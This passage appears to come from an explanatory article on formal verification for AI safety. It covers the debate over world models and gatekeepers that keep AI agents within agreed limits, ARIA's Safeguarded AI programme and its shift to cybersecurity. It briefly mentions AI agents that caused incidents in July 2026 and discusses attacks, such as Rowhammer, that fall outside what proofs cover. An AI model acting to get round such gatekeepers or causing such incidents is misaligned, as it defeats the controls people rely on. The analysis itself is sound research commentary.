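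DNA synthesis machines are a harder example. Dalrymple and colleagues want them to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating it in an entire human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. The starting data would be just as hard to get. Google's 2024 map of about a millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

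Ammann replies that a world model can be accurate without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct at 20 degrees and at 49. The robot's designers could likewise assume that the brakes slow it by between 1 and 2 metres per second every second. The verifier would then make the robot brake 10 metres from the wall, and it would stop safely on a wet or a dry floor. The drawback is that it would stop 6 metres short of the wall on a dry floor.

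Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. Researchers could model how each of a virus's proteins interacts with the proteins on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any of them could help the virus enter. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. This test is far more practical than simulating a body, but it covers only one kind of harm. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted directly into a human cell with gene-editing tools, which doesn't need to get in by itself.

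Steve Omohundro, another author of the 2024 proposal, proposes that a safety board approve sequences and that the machine make only those with the board's digital signature. The proof then has to show only that the machine checks signatures correctly, and it doesn't have to address the biology. Whether the approved sequences are safe depends on the board, which becomes part of the trusted base.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no secret changes to its circuits. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. Dickson expects that continuous physical inspections would still be necessary.

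Omohundro also disputes the need for complete data. If a mass m moves on a spring of stiffness k without friction, its total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, so its distance x from the resting point can never exceed √(2E/k). Calculating that limit requires only an upper limit on the energy, not the exact starting position. Engineers often look for quantities like this, but it seems unlikely that anyone will find one for a human brain or a city.

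### Hatfield-Dodds's objection

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library that about a million developers use. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one tool among several but thinks that many papers exaggerate what it can do for AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds says of combining a world model, specification and verifier that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on analysing the threats directly.

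Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down so that outsiders can challenge them. Moving the problem also helps if the new problem is easier to solve. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. A short program can confirm that a chess computer makes only legal moves, even if nobody understands why it chooses them.

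This is a good answer for systems with simple enough rules. A power grid is far more complicated than chess, but engineers understand its physics well. The harm a chatbot could do, however, depends on how people react to what they read, so the world model would have to include human minds. Ammann accepts this, and recommends the approach for fields with solid science, such as grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots.

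Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to build an adequate world model. An attacker has to predict the outcome of only one plan, but a proof has to cover every plan the system might choose.

In a later reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds adds that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems unfair, since the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, which is what the monitor checks. A better point in the same reply is that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to explain why the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to explain why it is necessary. The examples in the 2024 proposal do range widely. They include translating programs from C to Rust, which is a realistic task for formal verification,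 and a medical agent whose world model would be a model of the human body.

### Where the two sides still disagree

Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro agree on a lot about software. Dickson expects code verification to keep improving and thinks it will be important for power plants and water treatment. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software. Omohundro's main goal is infrastructure that hostile AI systems can't break into.

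Hatfield-Dodds doesn't consider better software security an AI safety plan, because it leaves open what to do about the powerful AI systems themselves. Ammann argues that secure infrastructure would limit the damage such systems could do, and that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses.

They also disagree about how well formal rules protect against a clever opponent. Omohundro notes that engineers already have detailed rules for building safe bridges, and that an AI system could prove its design follows them. One reader objected that these rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand, and that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every rule and still succeed. Omohundro agrees that current rules aren't good enough to prevent this and wants proofs that cover every attack in a defined class. Attackers may still find an attack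 outside that class. Omohundro's own example is Rowhammer, which reads certain memory cells over and over until neighbouring bits flip. A proof about a chip's digital logic would not rule this out, because in that logic, reading one cell never changes another.

Omohundro and Dickson have each turned out partly right about how soon AI would help with formal verification. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a mathematics PhD by 2026, and it now does. Dickson predicted that AI would not help much until it was far more capable than people. But Dickson mainly doubted that AI would help with world models and specifications, and AI models still often write formal statements that don't express what was intended.

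These disagreements matter for any law that requires proof before deployment. A law that covered every powerful AI system would in effect ban general-purpose language models, since nobody today can write the specification or the world model needed for the proof. Some people may want that, but they could argue for a ban directly. A law that covered only systems such as grid controllers would be much more realistic, but it wouldn't apply to agents like the two that caused the incidents in July 2026.

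### ARIA's £59 million programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA (2024) announced it as a project to build a gatekeeper that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits. Dalrymple directed the programme and planned three strands of work. Researchers would create a language and tools for world models and certificates, a new team would train AI models to use them, and others would apply the results.

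By the end of the programme, Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The field needed well-understood science, fairly predictable behaviour, and an existing controller for comparison.

The larger aim was a political agreement among governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside gatekeepers, which might be possible if the approach worked. Dalrymple's simplified game theory suggested that the agreement could hold if it lasted less than 15 years and gatekeepers delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

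In November 2025, ARIA dropped the second strand. It had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation and had invited proposals. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills without special training. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no team would win, and a colleague asked why they didn't just stop.

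ARIA later also cancelled its planned second round of funding for physical applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that this strand was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general chat interface. The plan assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous models openly available, but ARIA says recent progress has proved this wrong. Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

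Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new thesis from May 2026, redirects the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs on a large scale. It describes a timely international consensus on gatekeepers as less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices may follow as the tools improve. The programme ends in late 2027.

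ARIA changed course before anyone had built a gatekeeper, let alone tested one on a power grid, so this provides little evidence about whether Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right about world models. The change is a bigger setback for the political plan, which needed companies and governments to hold back their most powerful systems while the research caught up.

Choosing cybersecurity brings the programme closer to its critics, who already thought proofs could work for software. A world model for software can consist mostly of a processor and an operating system, as in the proofs that compiled programs cannot crash. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified components such as seL4 had already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the choice isn't simply a retreat, because Ammann had argued before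 the change that protecting infrastructure would be one of the first important uses of guaranteed safe AI.

Some of the old difficulties remain in the new thesis. Ammann writes that as proofs get easier, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. The thesis also lists as an open problem Dickson's question of how outsiders can know that a proof describes the system in front of them.

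### Results so far

The results ARIA has described are mostly groundwork. It lists 22 funded theory projects, including work on supermartingale certificates. ARIA expects the theory teams to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates.

Among its applications, ARIA highlights a project on supply chains for medicines. The project team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains, and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools. ARIA reports no certified controller or measured reduction in harm from this work.

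In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for cybersecurity was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that water systems, power grids and air traffic control now rely on. ARIA's funding call for security projects, which closed on 1 July 2026, had two tracks, one for teams that build and verify critical components and one for a team that attacks them. The attacking team can look for weaknesses that the proofs don't cover, such as the underlying hardware's vulnerability to a Rowhammer-style attack.
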